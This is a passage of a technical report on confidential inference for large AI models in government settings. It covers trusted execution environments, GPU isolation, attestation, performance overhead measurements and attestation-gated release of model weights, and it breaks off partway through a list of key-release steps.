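# Confidential inference for large AI models in government data centres: protecting hardware, weights and requests, and fitting defences to public-sector use

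## Who must be kept from seeing what when a model runs in a government data centre

Confidential inference means running an AI model so that the people who operate the computers cannot read the model or its users' requests. It depends on processors that isolate part of their memory, so that even the machine's own operating system cannot read it, and that can prove to a remote party which software is running there. It is particularly useful to governments because private companies own most of the strongest models, much of what officials would like to feed into them is secret, and the computers often belong to a third party.

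Suppose an analyst at a defence ministry wants a summary of a classified report. The ministry pays for access to a commercial model, which runs on machines owned and maintained by a contractor rather than by the ministry or the company that built the model. The report is encrypted when it crosses the network, but the contractor's machine has to decrypt it because the model can only process readable text. While the model runs, the machine's memory holds readable copies of both the report and the model. On an ordinary server, an administrator with the usual privileges could copy both.

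### The three parties and their secrets

The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and it wants to keep the weights secret. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has both them and the architecture (the order and layout of the calculations) has the model. The agency is the public body whose staff or systems send requests. The host operates the machines and may be a cloud company, a contractor or the government itself.

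| Party | Wants to hide from the developer | Wants to hide from the agency | Wants to hide from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | – | Weights and architecture | Weights and architecture |
| Agency | Requests and answers | – | Requests and answers |
| Host | Other customers' data, control of its machines | Other customers' data, control of its machines | – |

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, calls this a three-way "Trust Dilemma". The phrase comes from NVIDIA's web page *Confidential Computing for AI*. NVIDIA makes most of the chips in question and sells confidential computing as the remedy. Unlike the other two parties in the table, the host worries less about eavesdropping than about hostile code, because it lets strangers run programs on its machines and one of those programs may attack the building's other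 customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, adds that the host also wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets.

A system does not always need every protection in the table. If the ministry in the example used a model whose weights anyone can download, only the report would need protecting. If it ran a commercial model on its own premises, the report would stay in the ministry's hands, but the developer's weights would be exposed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat the two protections as independent, with separate designs that a system can combine.

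The table does not cover one leak, which Guo and Tomlinson list as a distillation attack. The agency is entitled to the model's answers, so hiding the weights does not stop someone from collecting enough answers to train a cheaper model that imitates the original.

### What lies in memory while the model runs

Inference means running a trained model on a request to produce an answer. The model's weights are numbers that take up much of the memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the count at hundreds of billions to a few trillion for the largest models of 2025. Software splits the text of the request into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes intermediate values from each token and stores some of them in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every later token. It then produces the answer one token at a time. For each one, the accelerator (the chip,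 usually a GPU, that does most of the arithmetic) often has to reload the weights and the cache, so these secrets stay in use until the answer is complete.

The cache needs the same protection as the request, because the model computes it from the request. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer on that chip may find remnants of the job's data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which the server that receives and tokenizes the user's text holds that text unencrypted, and the server that runs the model holds both the text and the weights unencrypted.

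Ordinary encryption cannot protect data while a processor is working on it. A good cipher removes any arithmetic relation between the numbers it encrypts, so multiplying an encrypted weight by an encrypted token value gives a product that decrypts to nonsense. Security engineers therefore distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in memory, while a processor works on it). Established encryption protects the first two well. Confidential computing means protecting data in use inside special hardware.

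### Why not compute on encrypted data?

Fully homomorphic encryption does preserve arithmetic. The agency would encrypt its report, the host would add and multiply the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the agency would decrypt the result. Nobody would need to trust the host's hardware.

Computing on encrypted data is slow largely because of the limits on multiplication. CKKS, the scheme that most language-model systems use, packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, and each ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications. The server then has to "bootstrap" it, a long computation that restores the allowance. A language model needs a very long chain of multiplications, and engineers add more when they use polynomials to replace functions that CKKS cannot evaluate directly. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language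 Model Decoding*, got 13 multiplications between bootstraps, and each bootstrap took 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, needed 1,072 bootstraps for each token of its answer. Bootstrapping took more than six of the roughly nine minutes (544 seconds) needed per token.

Other groups have done better by dividing the work differently. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, ran Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, at under 100 seconds per token on a GPU. Their system keeps the cache encrypted from one token to the next, but the user's computer has to take part at every step, a requirement that Kanpak and Unat's design avoids. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, passed a 128-token input through all 32 layers of the same model in 366 seconds on one H100. Lim, Agrawal and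 El Abbadi (2026), in their tutorial *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, judged existing systems "far from practical deployment".

That verdict already needs some softening. On 30 November 2026 the start-up Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted requests using eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The company's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), gives the speed as two tokens per second; Belfort's *Current limitations* page gives 1.7. Either is fast enough to classify short documents overnight. But Bel-0 would not help the analyst with the forty-page report, because it accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. It also serves only one request at a time. Belfort concedes that the model falls far short of the best ones, and is aiming for 27 and 70 billion weights in the next two generations, still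 well below the largest models. The preview is for test data only, because all its users share one secret key generated from a published seed, although the announcement implies that only the user holds the key. Testers have run it with their own keys, so the method does not require a shared one.

Speed aside, these systems fit the three-party problem badly because they leave the weights in plaintext on the server. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights, and Yu and colleagues hide them only from the user because they assume that the server belongs to the model's owner. If a separate host runs the server, it can read the developer's weights. Encrypting the weights as well would mean multiplying ciphertexts by ciphertexts throughout, which Lim and colleagues rank among the most computationally demanding operations after bootstrapping. In a scheme with a single secret key,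 the agency that can decrypt the answer could also decrypt the weights if it obtained the encrypted copy.

For large proprietary models, the choice for now is hardware-based protection. The agency and the developer give up a mathematical guarantee and accept one that depends on the chip maker having built its product correctly.

### Isolation and proof

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated space where the processor works on unencrypted data. Nothing outside it can access that data, including the host operating system's kernel and the hypervisor (the program that divides one computer into several virtual ones). The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would otherwise let an operator pause a program and inspect it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that software alone could not provide this protection, because whoever controls the kernel can load another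 module that disables it. A TEE may hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's *Confidential Computing* paper says a TEE is meant to exclude the underlying software, the administrators and the cloud's other tenants.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one byte of the file gives a different string. The machine takes its measurements as it starts, covering the early boot process, the operating system and the program itself. A measurement identifies the software but does not show whether it is safe, so a program that quietly copies every request to a log can still have a valid measurement. This matters most to the agency, because the program inside the TEE may well come from the developer, and a TEE that shuts out the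 host does not restrain the code it contains. Someone the agency trusts has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the reported measurement.

Attestation gives a remote party a hardware-signed report of which measured software is running on which chip. The recipient checks the signature, compares the measurement with one it has already approved, and sends nothing secret until both checks pass. The attestation report can also include a fresh public key whose private half never leaves the TEE. The analyst's computer encrypts the classified report with that key, so the contractor's machines can pass it along but cannot read it. A developer can use the same kind of attestation report to decide whether to release the key that decrypts its weights. Homomorphic encryption offers no equivalent at present. Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model from the one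 requested without the user knowing. The hardware's signing key is a single point of failure for attestation, since anyone who steals it can forge reports.

### Four places to put the machines

In a commercial government cloud, a cloud company sets aside part of its infrastructure for public bodies and runs it under government rules. All three parties are separate, and the agency's work runs on the same management system that the host's staff and other customers use. This is close to the case that confidential inference was designed for.

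In a classified cloud, the company still operates the machines, but they run on networks separate from the internet and the staff have security clearance. Clearance limits who can access the system, but it does little for the developer, whose own engineers may not be allowed into the facility that holds its weights.

At an air-gapped government site, which has no network connection to the outside, the agency often hosts the model itself. Its requests never leave the site, so they are reasonably safe from outsiders. The remaining problem is almost entirely the developer's, who must keep the model's weights from the agency. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list installing a model on a customer's premises without giving the customer the weights among the purposes of confidential inference. The air gap makes this harder because a developer's key server outside the building cannot exchange messages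 directly with a machine inside it.

The last setting is a data centre in another country. A ministry may send its requests to a model hosted abroad, or a developer may send its weights to the ministry's country. The requests or weights then come under a foreign legal system, and the host may have to obey a government that is neither the developer's nor the ministry's.

### The attackers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's machines, network and storage. Each party also treats the other two as possible attackers. In practice, the attacker could be any of several quite different people, and the defences work better against some of them than others.

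Outside hackers must first get into the system. They may come through the gateway that accepts requests, or rent space on the same hardware and break out of their own virtual machine. They may also tamper with software before it reaches the data centre, and an air gap protects least against this route. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 incident in which a malicious component got into the supply chain of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building and running models. Even if hackers steal only encrypted weights, they can store the file and decrypt it later if someone steals the key or breaks the cipher.

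A rogue administrator already has access to the servers and can read their memory or copy their disks without an exploit. Staff can also use the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on a server's motherboard, to restart the machine remotely, change its boot settings and replace its firmware, all beneath the operating system. TEEs are designed to keep this administrator out. NVIDIA says developers cannot trust the host's operating system, hypervisor or root administrator not to take the model.

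A host under orders is harder to deter, because its staff break no rule by complying. A court or a security service may tell the operator to copy a customer's data, perhaps in secret, and even honest, well-vetted staff will do it. If the TEE is not breached, the operator can hand over only ciphertext, unless it also controls the key management service, which stores the decryption keys and decides who may use them. In that case it can decrypt the data and obey the order in full.

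A state with physical access can attack the chips themselves. It may tamper with servers before delivery or open them afterwards. In a cold-boot attack, for example, an intruder reads memory chips in the short time they hold their contents after losing power. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, promises only that reading a TEE will not be "an economically or logically viable attack", and an intelligence service may be able to afford an attack that is too expensive for a criminal. The research organisation RAND grades protection for weights from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the most capable states, and physical defences count heavily at the top of the scale. Alongside the 2025 design paper, Anthropic said that for now it would rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. A developer whose model runs on a government's own site has no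 such provider, because the host is itself a state with physical access.

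## How processors and accelerators isolate the computation, and what that costs

The analyst's report reaches the contractor's server encrypted, and the summary must also leave encrypted. While the server processes the report, it is readable in the processor's memory and in the GPU's. Without further protection, it would also be readable on the connection between them and, for a large model, on the links between GPUs. The hardware protects each of these places with a different mechanism. Some barely reduce the server's output, but others can cut it by more than a third if the software is badly matched to them.

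### In the processor

The server decrypts the report inside a confidential virtual machine. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). An NVIDIA GPU cannot provide confidential computing alone. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies a processor with TDX or SEV, and recommends the SNP version on AMD chips because it also resists tampering.

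Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's version works. A small security processor on the same chip creates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the part of the chip that reads and writes the memory modules. The hypervisor cannot access the connection that carries the key. The controller then encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts whatever it reads back. The processor's cores work on the analyst's text in plain form, but the memory modules hold only ciphertext, so an administrator who copies the server's memory gets nothing readable.

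The hypervisor still has to share the processor among virtual machines. Whenever it pauses one, the processor encrypts and saves that machine's registers, which hold the values being worked on, before the hypervisor takes over. The hypervisor also keeps the table that maps each page of the virtual machine's memory to a physical location. A hostile hypervisor could use that table to replace a current page with an old copy, without decrypting either. SEV-SNP therefore checks memory accesses against a second table, the Reverse Map Table, and raises a fault if the hypervisor has swapped or remapped a page.

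TDX relies on similar mechanisms, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, an ETH Zurich study by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025). If a TDX machine spans two processors, a cryptographic unit also encrypts the traffic between them. Neither product can stop the host from switching the machine off. AMD's design has a more awkward limit, according to Asad and colleagues. The customer does not have to trust the cloud company's hypervisor, but the company usually owns the building too, so the customer has to trust it not to physically attack the running chip.

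### From the processor to the GPU

A GPU ordinarily reads the processor's memory directly. A confidential virtual machine blocks that access because the GPU is an outside device. The virtual machine and GPU instead exchange ciphertext through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach and the host can also read.

The virtual machine and the GPU need shared keys before they can exchange encrypted data. As the machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine carries out a key exchange with the GPU's firmware, and both sides derive their later keys from the result. NVIDIA publishes only outlines of the process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it for the H100 by instrumenting the open parts of the driver and intercepting calls to and from the closed ones. The paper lists 44 keys, with separate keys for copying data,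 sending commands and reporting faults. The virtual machine also checks the GPU's attestation before sending it any work.

The report then crosses in three steps:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the report's tokens and puts the ciphertext in the bounce buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices.
3. The copy engine confirms that nobody has altered the data and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory.

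The answer returns by the same route. The developer's weights also cross this way when the server loads the model. Both ends keep a counter that they advance after every message and use in the encryption, so if the host records a message and sends it again, decryption fails.

Data is no longer encrypted once it is inside the GPU, but a firewall there blocks the host from the protected region. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the window through which a host normally sees the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 positions still returned values, and since NVIDIA does not document what those registers do, the researchers asked it to explain why they are exposed. Gu and colleagues' reconstruction and later measurements contradict some descriptions of the GPU's memory as encrypted,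 including the one in the benchmark study that supplies most of the cost figures below. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to probe them, and NVIDIA does not promise to stop attacks that sophisticated.

The processor must also send the GPU commands. A command to run one small program on the GPU is called a kernel launch (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), and a model needs hundreds or thousands of them. The host could redirect the computation if these commands were unprotected, so the driver signs or encrypts them. Gu and colleagues found that some of the bookkeeping around management commands stays readable, so the host can follow their progress but cannot read their contents.

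When the job ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again. This addresses Guo and Tomlinson's warning that the next customer might find leftover data.

### Between GPUs

Developers split a model too large for one GPU across several, which exchange intermediate results many times for every token. NVIDIA's GPUs exchange them over NVLink, a fast connection inside the server. These results, like the key-value cache, need the same protection as the request.

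NVIDIA's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) does not encrypt NVLink traffic. The host assigns all eight GPUs in the server to a single confidential virtual machine, so no other customer shares the links, but someone who tapped them could read the traffic. The Blackwell generation (B200 and B300) encrypts NVLink and lets the host divide a server's eight GPUs among several customers. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on a B300 server, each with two GPUs, and each machine saw only its own pair. They identify a gap in attestation, which does not yet cover the host program that sets up the links or the routes that program chooses.

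Traffic between servers is harder to protect. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data for another server therefore has to go through the bounce buffer and the processor at each end. This gives agencies that want to run the largest models a strong reason to keep each copy of a model inside one server.

### The debugging tools

The tools engineers use to find faults in a GPU would also show an attacker what it is computing. Confidential mode therefore disables the performance counters and the JTAG port, a hardware debugging connection. It also lets the baseboard management controller read only basic health information from the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that leaves encryption on but restores the counters, so engineers can tune the software before the machine handles secret data.

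These restrictions affect speed as well as maintenance. Many serving programs time several versions of a calculation at startup and keep the fastest. In confidential mode the usual GPU timer becomes unreliable and can give negative durations, so the program may choose a slow version unless engineers switch to a different clock. If a protected server slows down in production, staff can time requests end to end and profile the processor, but they cannot profile the GPU.

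### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide systems into two designs. In one, native protection, the accelerator itself decrypts data, isolates its memory and produces an attestation. This can work without a TEE on the processor if only the accelerator holds the decryption key, because the host's software then just passes ciphertext along. NVIDIA's GPUs need a TEE on both the processor and the GPU. The analyst's text is therefore readable in the virtual machine as well as in the GPU, so the agency also has to trust the virtual machine's software.

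The alternative is bridging, which extends the processor's TEE to an accelerator that has no protection of its own. Either the hardware or hypervisor gives the TEE exclusive use of the accelerator, or the designers treat an entire virtual machine and everything attached to it as the TEE. Other software on the server then cannot access the accelerator.

Bridging leaves data unencrypted as it travels from the processor to the accelerator. A bus analyser, a common piece of test equipment, can be connected between the two to record everything that passes, including the weights as the model loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the design "not airtight" and add that the accelerator would still need its own isolation and memory encryption, with its debugging features turned off. Bridging can keep out a remote administrator but offers little protection against a technician who opens the server,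 so it is a poor choice for a developer whose weights are held at a government's own site.

Amazon's Nitro System isolates virtual machines and smaller enclaves on the processor's side. Amazon designed it to give its own operators no access, and an outside reviewer has examined that claim. This doesn't establish how data is protected once it is sent to an accelerator. An agency offered a model on Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs should therefore ask whether the accelerator itself decrypts data and signs an attestation, or whether a processor TEE attests on its behalf. Researchers have also built confidential designs for other kinds of AI chip, and Gu and colleagues note that researchers have generally been freer to customise that hardware than NVIDIA's.

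### What NVIDIA's newest generation changes

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area from one server to a rack. Its NVL72 system has 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus among them, including the whole NVLink network. NVIDIA says the system is in full production. A developer could spread one model across far more than eight GPUs without sending the model's intermediate results through bounce buffers and an ordinary network.

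The rack also changes which companies the agency has to trust. NVIDIA designs both the GPU and the Arm-compatible Vera processor, so it supplies the protection for both. On earlier systems, Intel or AMD supplied the processor's protection.

A standard called TDISP would remove the bounce buffer altogether. The virtual machine verifies the GPU and then admits it to the TEE. The PCIe hardware encrypts the connection, and the GPU can read the virtual machine's memory directly. The processor, GPU and operating system must all support TDISP. Blackwell's hardware does, but according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe connection in February 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that Rubin's confidential mode will perform about as well as unprotected operation.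 The measurements that follow are from Hopper and Blackwell systems that use bounce buffers.

### What each boundary costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this isolation affects performance. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight B200s and the same disks, once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with both off. They tested only speed and assumed that the protection works. Both work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing.

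Their figures, together with those of Yin and Wang and of Chrapek and colleagues, give a cost for each part of the analyst's route:

| Where the data is | Without protection | With protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's memory (model running on the processor alone) | Ordinary virtual machine | 3 to 7% lower throughput under TDX | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Bulk copy from processor to GPU | 55.5 GB per second | 11.3 GB per second | Yin and Wang, B300 |
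| One kernel launch | 3.45 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |
| Matrix multiplication inside the GPU | 1,574 trillion operations per second | 1,570 trillion | Yin and Wang, B300 |
| Short message between GPUs | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |

Isolation adds almost no overhead to the arithmetic, as one would expect if the GPU works on unencrypted memory behind a firewall. Nearly all the overhead comes from moving data and commands across the boundaries.

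The slow bulk copy matters mainly when the server loads a model, because the weights then stay in the GPU and each new token requires only a few kilobytes to cross the encrypted connection. Even during loading, most of the delay comes from the standard loading software rather than the connection. Yin and Wang used that software to load an open model with 59 GiB of weights into a confidential GPU, which took 287 seconds. At 11.3 GB per second, the weights would need less than six seconds to cross. A loader that set up several encrypted channels beforehand and used them at once finished in 8.4 seconds. The difference matters to an agency that wants to restart a failed server quickly or switch models during the day.

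Confidential computing reduces the speed of large transfers between GPUs and adds a fixed delay to each message, which slows short messages most. Asad and Grunseid found that large transfers lost 11 to 18% of their speed, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. They report a 10% loss for operations that combine results from several GPUs, but the speeds in their own table (185 GB per second falling to 156 in one case, 149 falling to 130 in the other) give losses of 16% and 13%. They attribute the whole slowdown to NVLink encryption, but *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference, compared eight B300s with eight H200s. Confidential computing added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange on the B300s and 9 to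 13 on the H200s, although the H200s do not encrypt NVLink. Most of the fixed delay must therefore come from something else, and Verma and Drean suspect the work that NVIDIA's firmware does before each exchange.

An agency with modest needs could avoid the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on Intel processors inside TDX. Throughput was 5.5 to 10.7% lower than on the same machine without virtualisation, but the model still produced text faster than most people read. The loss was 12 to 24% when the model was spread across two processors.

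### Where a 2.41-fold slowdown comes from

Asad and Grunseid report that inference loses 1 to 3% of its performance with well-chosen settings, while standard serving software lost 30 to 40% on the same hardware. They attribute much of the difference to kernel launches, based on an experiment that a reader can check by hand.

They wrote a test program that imitates a language model with 36 layers producing a token for each of eight users. Every layer needs five matrix multiplications, and one more at the end gives 181 kernel launches per step. In a separate test, protection had added about 12 microseconds to each launch. The expected delay per step is therefore

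181 launches × 12 microseconds ≈ 2,170 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured delay was larger, at 3.7 milliseconds per step. A step took 2.644 milliseconds without protection and 6.358 milliseconds with it, or 2.41 times as long.

Asad and Grunseid then recorded all the launches as a CUDA graph, an NVIDIA software feature that stores a fixed sequence of launches on the GPU and replays it with one command. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the processor sent one command per step instead of 181. A step took 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, so the slowdown fell to 1.04 times.

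The paper does not explain the 1.5 milliseconds that its estimate misses, but its other figures suggest an explanation. Protection added only 89 microseconds to the graph version, so very little of the 3.7-millisecond delay can come from the arithmetic. Almost all of it must come from issuing the launches separately, which adds about 20 microseconds per launch. That is plausible, because Asad and Grunseid call their 12 microseconds a floor and measured about 31 microseconds per launch when all eight GPUs formed one protected group. In Verma and Drean's measurements on a B300, launch time rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, an increase of nearly 19. The 2.2-millisecond estimate therefore identifies the right cause but assumes too little added time per launch.

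Real serving software usually cannot record a whole step as one graph. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, breaks the graph at every attention layer (where the model relates each token to the earlier ones) and still sends about 185 commands per step. In Asad and Grunseid's test with a nine-billion-weight model, each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer under protection, and throughput fell by a third. They treat this as precise confirmation of their figure of 12 microseconds per launch. The figure fits well here, but it fell 40% short in their own test program, so using it as a constant to predict the speed of a new system is risky.

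Yin and Wang of Phala traced the slowdown in vLLM on a B300 to a different cause. Their protected run took 1.56 seconds longer than the unprotected one, and 1.54 of those seconds came from a single type of operation, which allocates new memory and copies a small amount of data from it to the GPU. The program made 1,138 of these copies, and each took 44 times as long as in the unprotected run. Yin and Wang conclude that launches hardly mattered. But Verma and Drean found that switching off CUDA graphs in vLLM added another 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead, which is hard to explain unless launches do matter. The studies used different models and software versions, and both causes may be real. In either case, the remedy is to cross between processor and GPU less often.

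### Why standard software loses a third of its speed

Serving software normally hides the delay of copying each new token from the GPU to the processor by preparing the next step during the transfer. In confidential mode, the copy instruction blocks the program until the encrypted transfer finishes, and the GPU sits idle in the meantime.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with SGLang, another open-source serving program, and an eight-billion-weight model on one B200. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection cut the share of time the GPU was busy from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell by 39%. With 16 requests, throughput fell by 34%. A model whose design already prevented this overlap lost only about 2% of its throughput.

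The remedy is to give the blocked copy to a separate worker thread so that the main program can continue. In one of Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests, this and related patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. Their headline figure for a patched single GPU, a loss of under 1%, comes from a model with 72 billion weights, which needs more computation per token than the small model that lost 39%. Even the larger model still lost 6.5% with one combination of long inputs and long answers.

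An operator who cannot install patches can recover part of the lost throughput by turning off vLLM's overlapping of steps. When Yin and Wang did this on a protected B300, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. Operators would not normally choose this setting because it slows an unprotected server.

### Long reports and short summaries

The low figures for large models also depend on the kind of request. Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 229 billion weights for each token. With inputs of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, the overhead of protection was about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the output of eight, so using more GPUs than the model needed mainly added traffic.

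With the same input but an answer of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read the input, and a long answer spreads that overhead across more tokens. Government work often involves long inputs and short answers. The analyst's report might run to 25,000 tokens or more, and the ministry wants a summary of a few hundred.

For such requests, the loss depends heavily on how the developer divides the model among the GPUs. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share every calculation and must combine their results at each layer. With inputs of 32,000 tokens and answers of 256, a version of MiniMax that divided its attention layers this way lost 14.5%. A Qwen model with 397 billion weights, which gave each GPU complete attention layers and divided only the requests and the experts, lost 1.9%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the gap to the layout.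 The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the layout may not explain all of it. However, the losses moved in opposite directions as the inputs grew longer, which supports their account.

Training involves even more communication between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that a training step on eight B200s took 11 to 13% longer in the usual 16-bit number format and 24% longer in a more compact 8-bit format. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 32% when they adapted existing models to new data. The highest losses came from LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights, because it involves less computation for the same amount of coordination. An agency that adapts a model to its own classified files would probably want to use LoRA, so it should plan for the upper end of that range.

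### How far the other measurements agree

NVIDIA has also published tests of its B300s. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but the company's results for a 397-billion-weight model show losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, with losses of 2% or less in only two of the fourteen settings. NVIDIA used patched software, as Asad and Grunseid did for their best results.

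Three studies of the older H100 give less consistent results. Chrapek and colleagues found a loss of 4 to 8%, which shrank as inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a rented Google Cloud machine and reported gaps of 17.7 and 21.1%, as a share of the slower, protected speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, which the other studies use, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5%. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford found a loss of 22% for a three-billion-weight model and 0.3% for one with 32 billion.

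| Measured by | Hardware | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | 229 billion weights, patched | 1.5 to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 8 billion weights, standard | 34 to 39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397 billion weights, patched | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | 26 to 35 billion weights, standard | 13 to 28% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4 to 8% |
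| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7 and 30 billion weights | 15.0 and 17.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3 to 32 billion weights | 22% down to 0.3% |

The larger model in Wang and colleagues' tests lost more performance, apparently contradicting the Stanford result, but it does less work per token than the smaller one. It is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses only about three billion of its weights for each token, while the smaller model uses seven billion. If most of the overhead is a fixed delay per step, the model that does less work per step should lose the larger share of its performance, as it did. Yin and Wang's results follow the same pattern, with losses of 25 to 28% for mixture-of-experts models and 13 to 14% for models that use all their weights. However, a fixed delay doesn't explain why the Stanford group saw the overhead rise again when the GPU handled 32 or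 more requests together, since the delay should then matter less.

A fixed delay takes up a larger share of the running time on a faster chip. When Yin and Wang ran the same software on two GPUs, the loss was about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper and slower Blackwell chip, and 26% on the B300. Rubin's GPUs are faster, so their percentage loss could be larger even as total output rises, unless TDISP or better software shortens the crossings.

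Users may notice delay more than lost throughput. Verma and Drean found that, on a single B300 or a full server of them, confidential mode increased the wait between tokens. The increase ranged from about 1% with software adapted to that mode to more than 100% with standard vLLM and few simultaneous requests. Biderman and colleagues measured an additional delay of 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat while the user's computer checked the attestation. A system can avoid repeating that check for every request.

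For an agency ordering hardware, the most useful result may be the load at which a server reaches its limit. In Wang and colleagues' test, the protected H100 running the Qwen model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one kept improving until about 40. A trial with a few users would not reveal this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for similar single-H100 systems, then testing with realistic traffic. That margin matters most at an air-gapped site, which cannot send overflow to a public cloud.

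## Releasing the weights only to an approved machine

The isolation described so far protects weights that are already inside the server. The developer first has to get them there, usually across networks and disks that the host controls. An encrypted file is useless without its key, so the developer can send it almost anywhere, and the contractor in the ministry's example could keep it on ordinary disks. But the developer has to control which machine receives the key. NVIDIA's published reference architecture for running proprietary models on customer-controlled machines depends on a key service that releases the key only after a successful attestation.

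### Two keys

Developers commonly protect weights with envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, held in the key management service (KMS), encrypts the data key. The wrapped data key can travel with the weights because nobody can use it without the KMS.

This arrangement suits very large files because the KMS has to process only the data key. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, while a 256-bit data key is 32 bytes. The developer can replace the wrapping key, or use a different one for each data centre, without re-encrypting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one KMS key, since an attacker who obtained it could decrypt them all. They also warn that weights are large enough to exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt under one key. AES-GCM, a standard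 cipher, can encrypt only about 64 GiB in a single message, so the developer has to split the file.

A well-built KMS never exports the wrapping key. It performs a few operations, such as decrypting a data key, for callers its policy allows. An attacker therefore needs permission under that policy to read the weights, rather than a copy of the wrapping key. This is safer than passing keys around, but it makes the policy a target.

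### How the key reaches the machine

With envelope encryption, the reference design by Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and architecture with a data key and puts the encrypted files in the host's storage.
2. The KMS encrypts the data key with the wrapping key, and the developer stores the result with the weights.
3. The host starts a TEE containing a loader, a program that can decrypt and run a model. The hardware measures the loader and its settings.
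4. The loader generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private half inside the TEE. The hardware signs an attestation report containing the measurement and the public half.
5. The loader sends the report and the wrapped data key to the KMS over an encrypted connection. The host's software relays the messages, because the TEE has no other route out.
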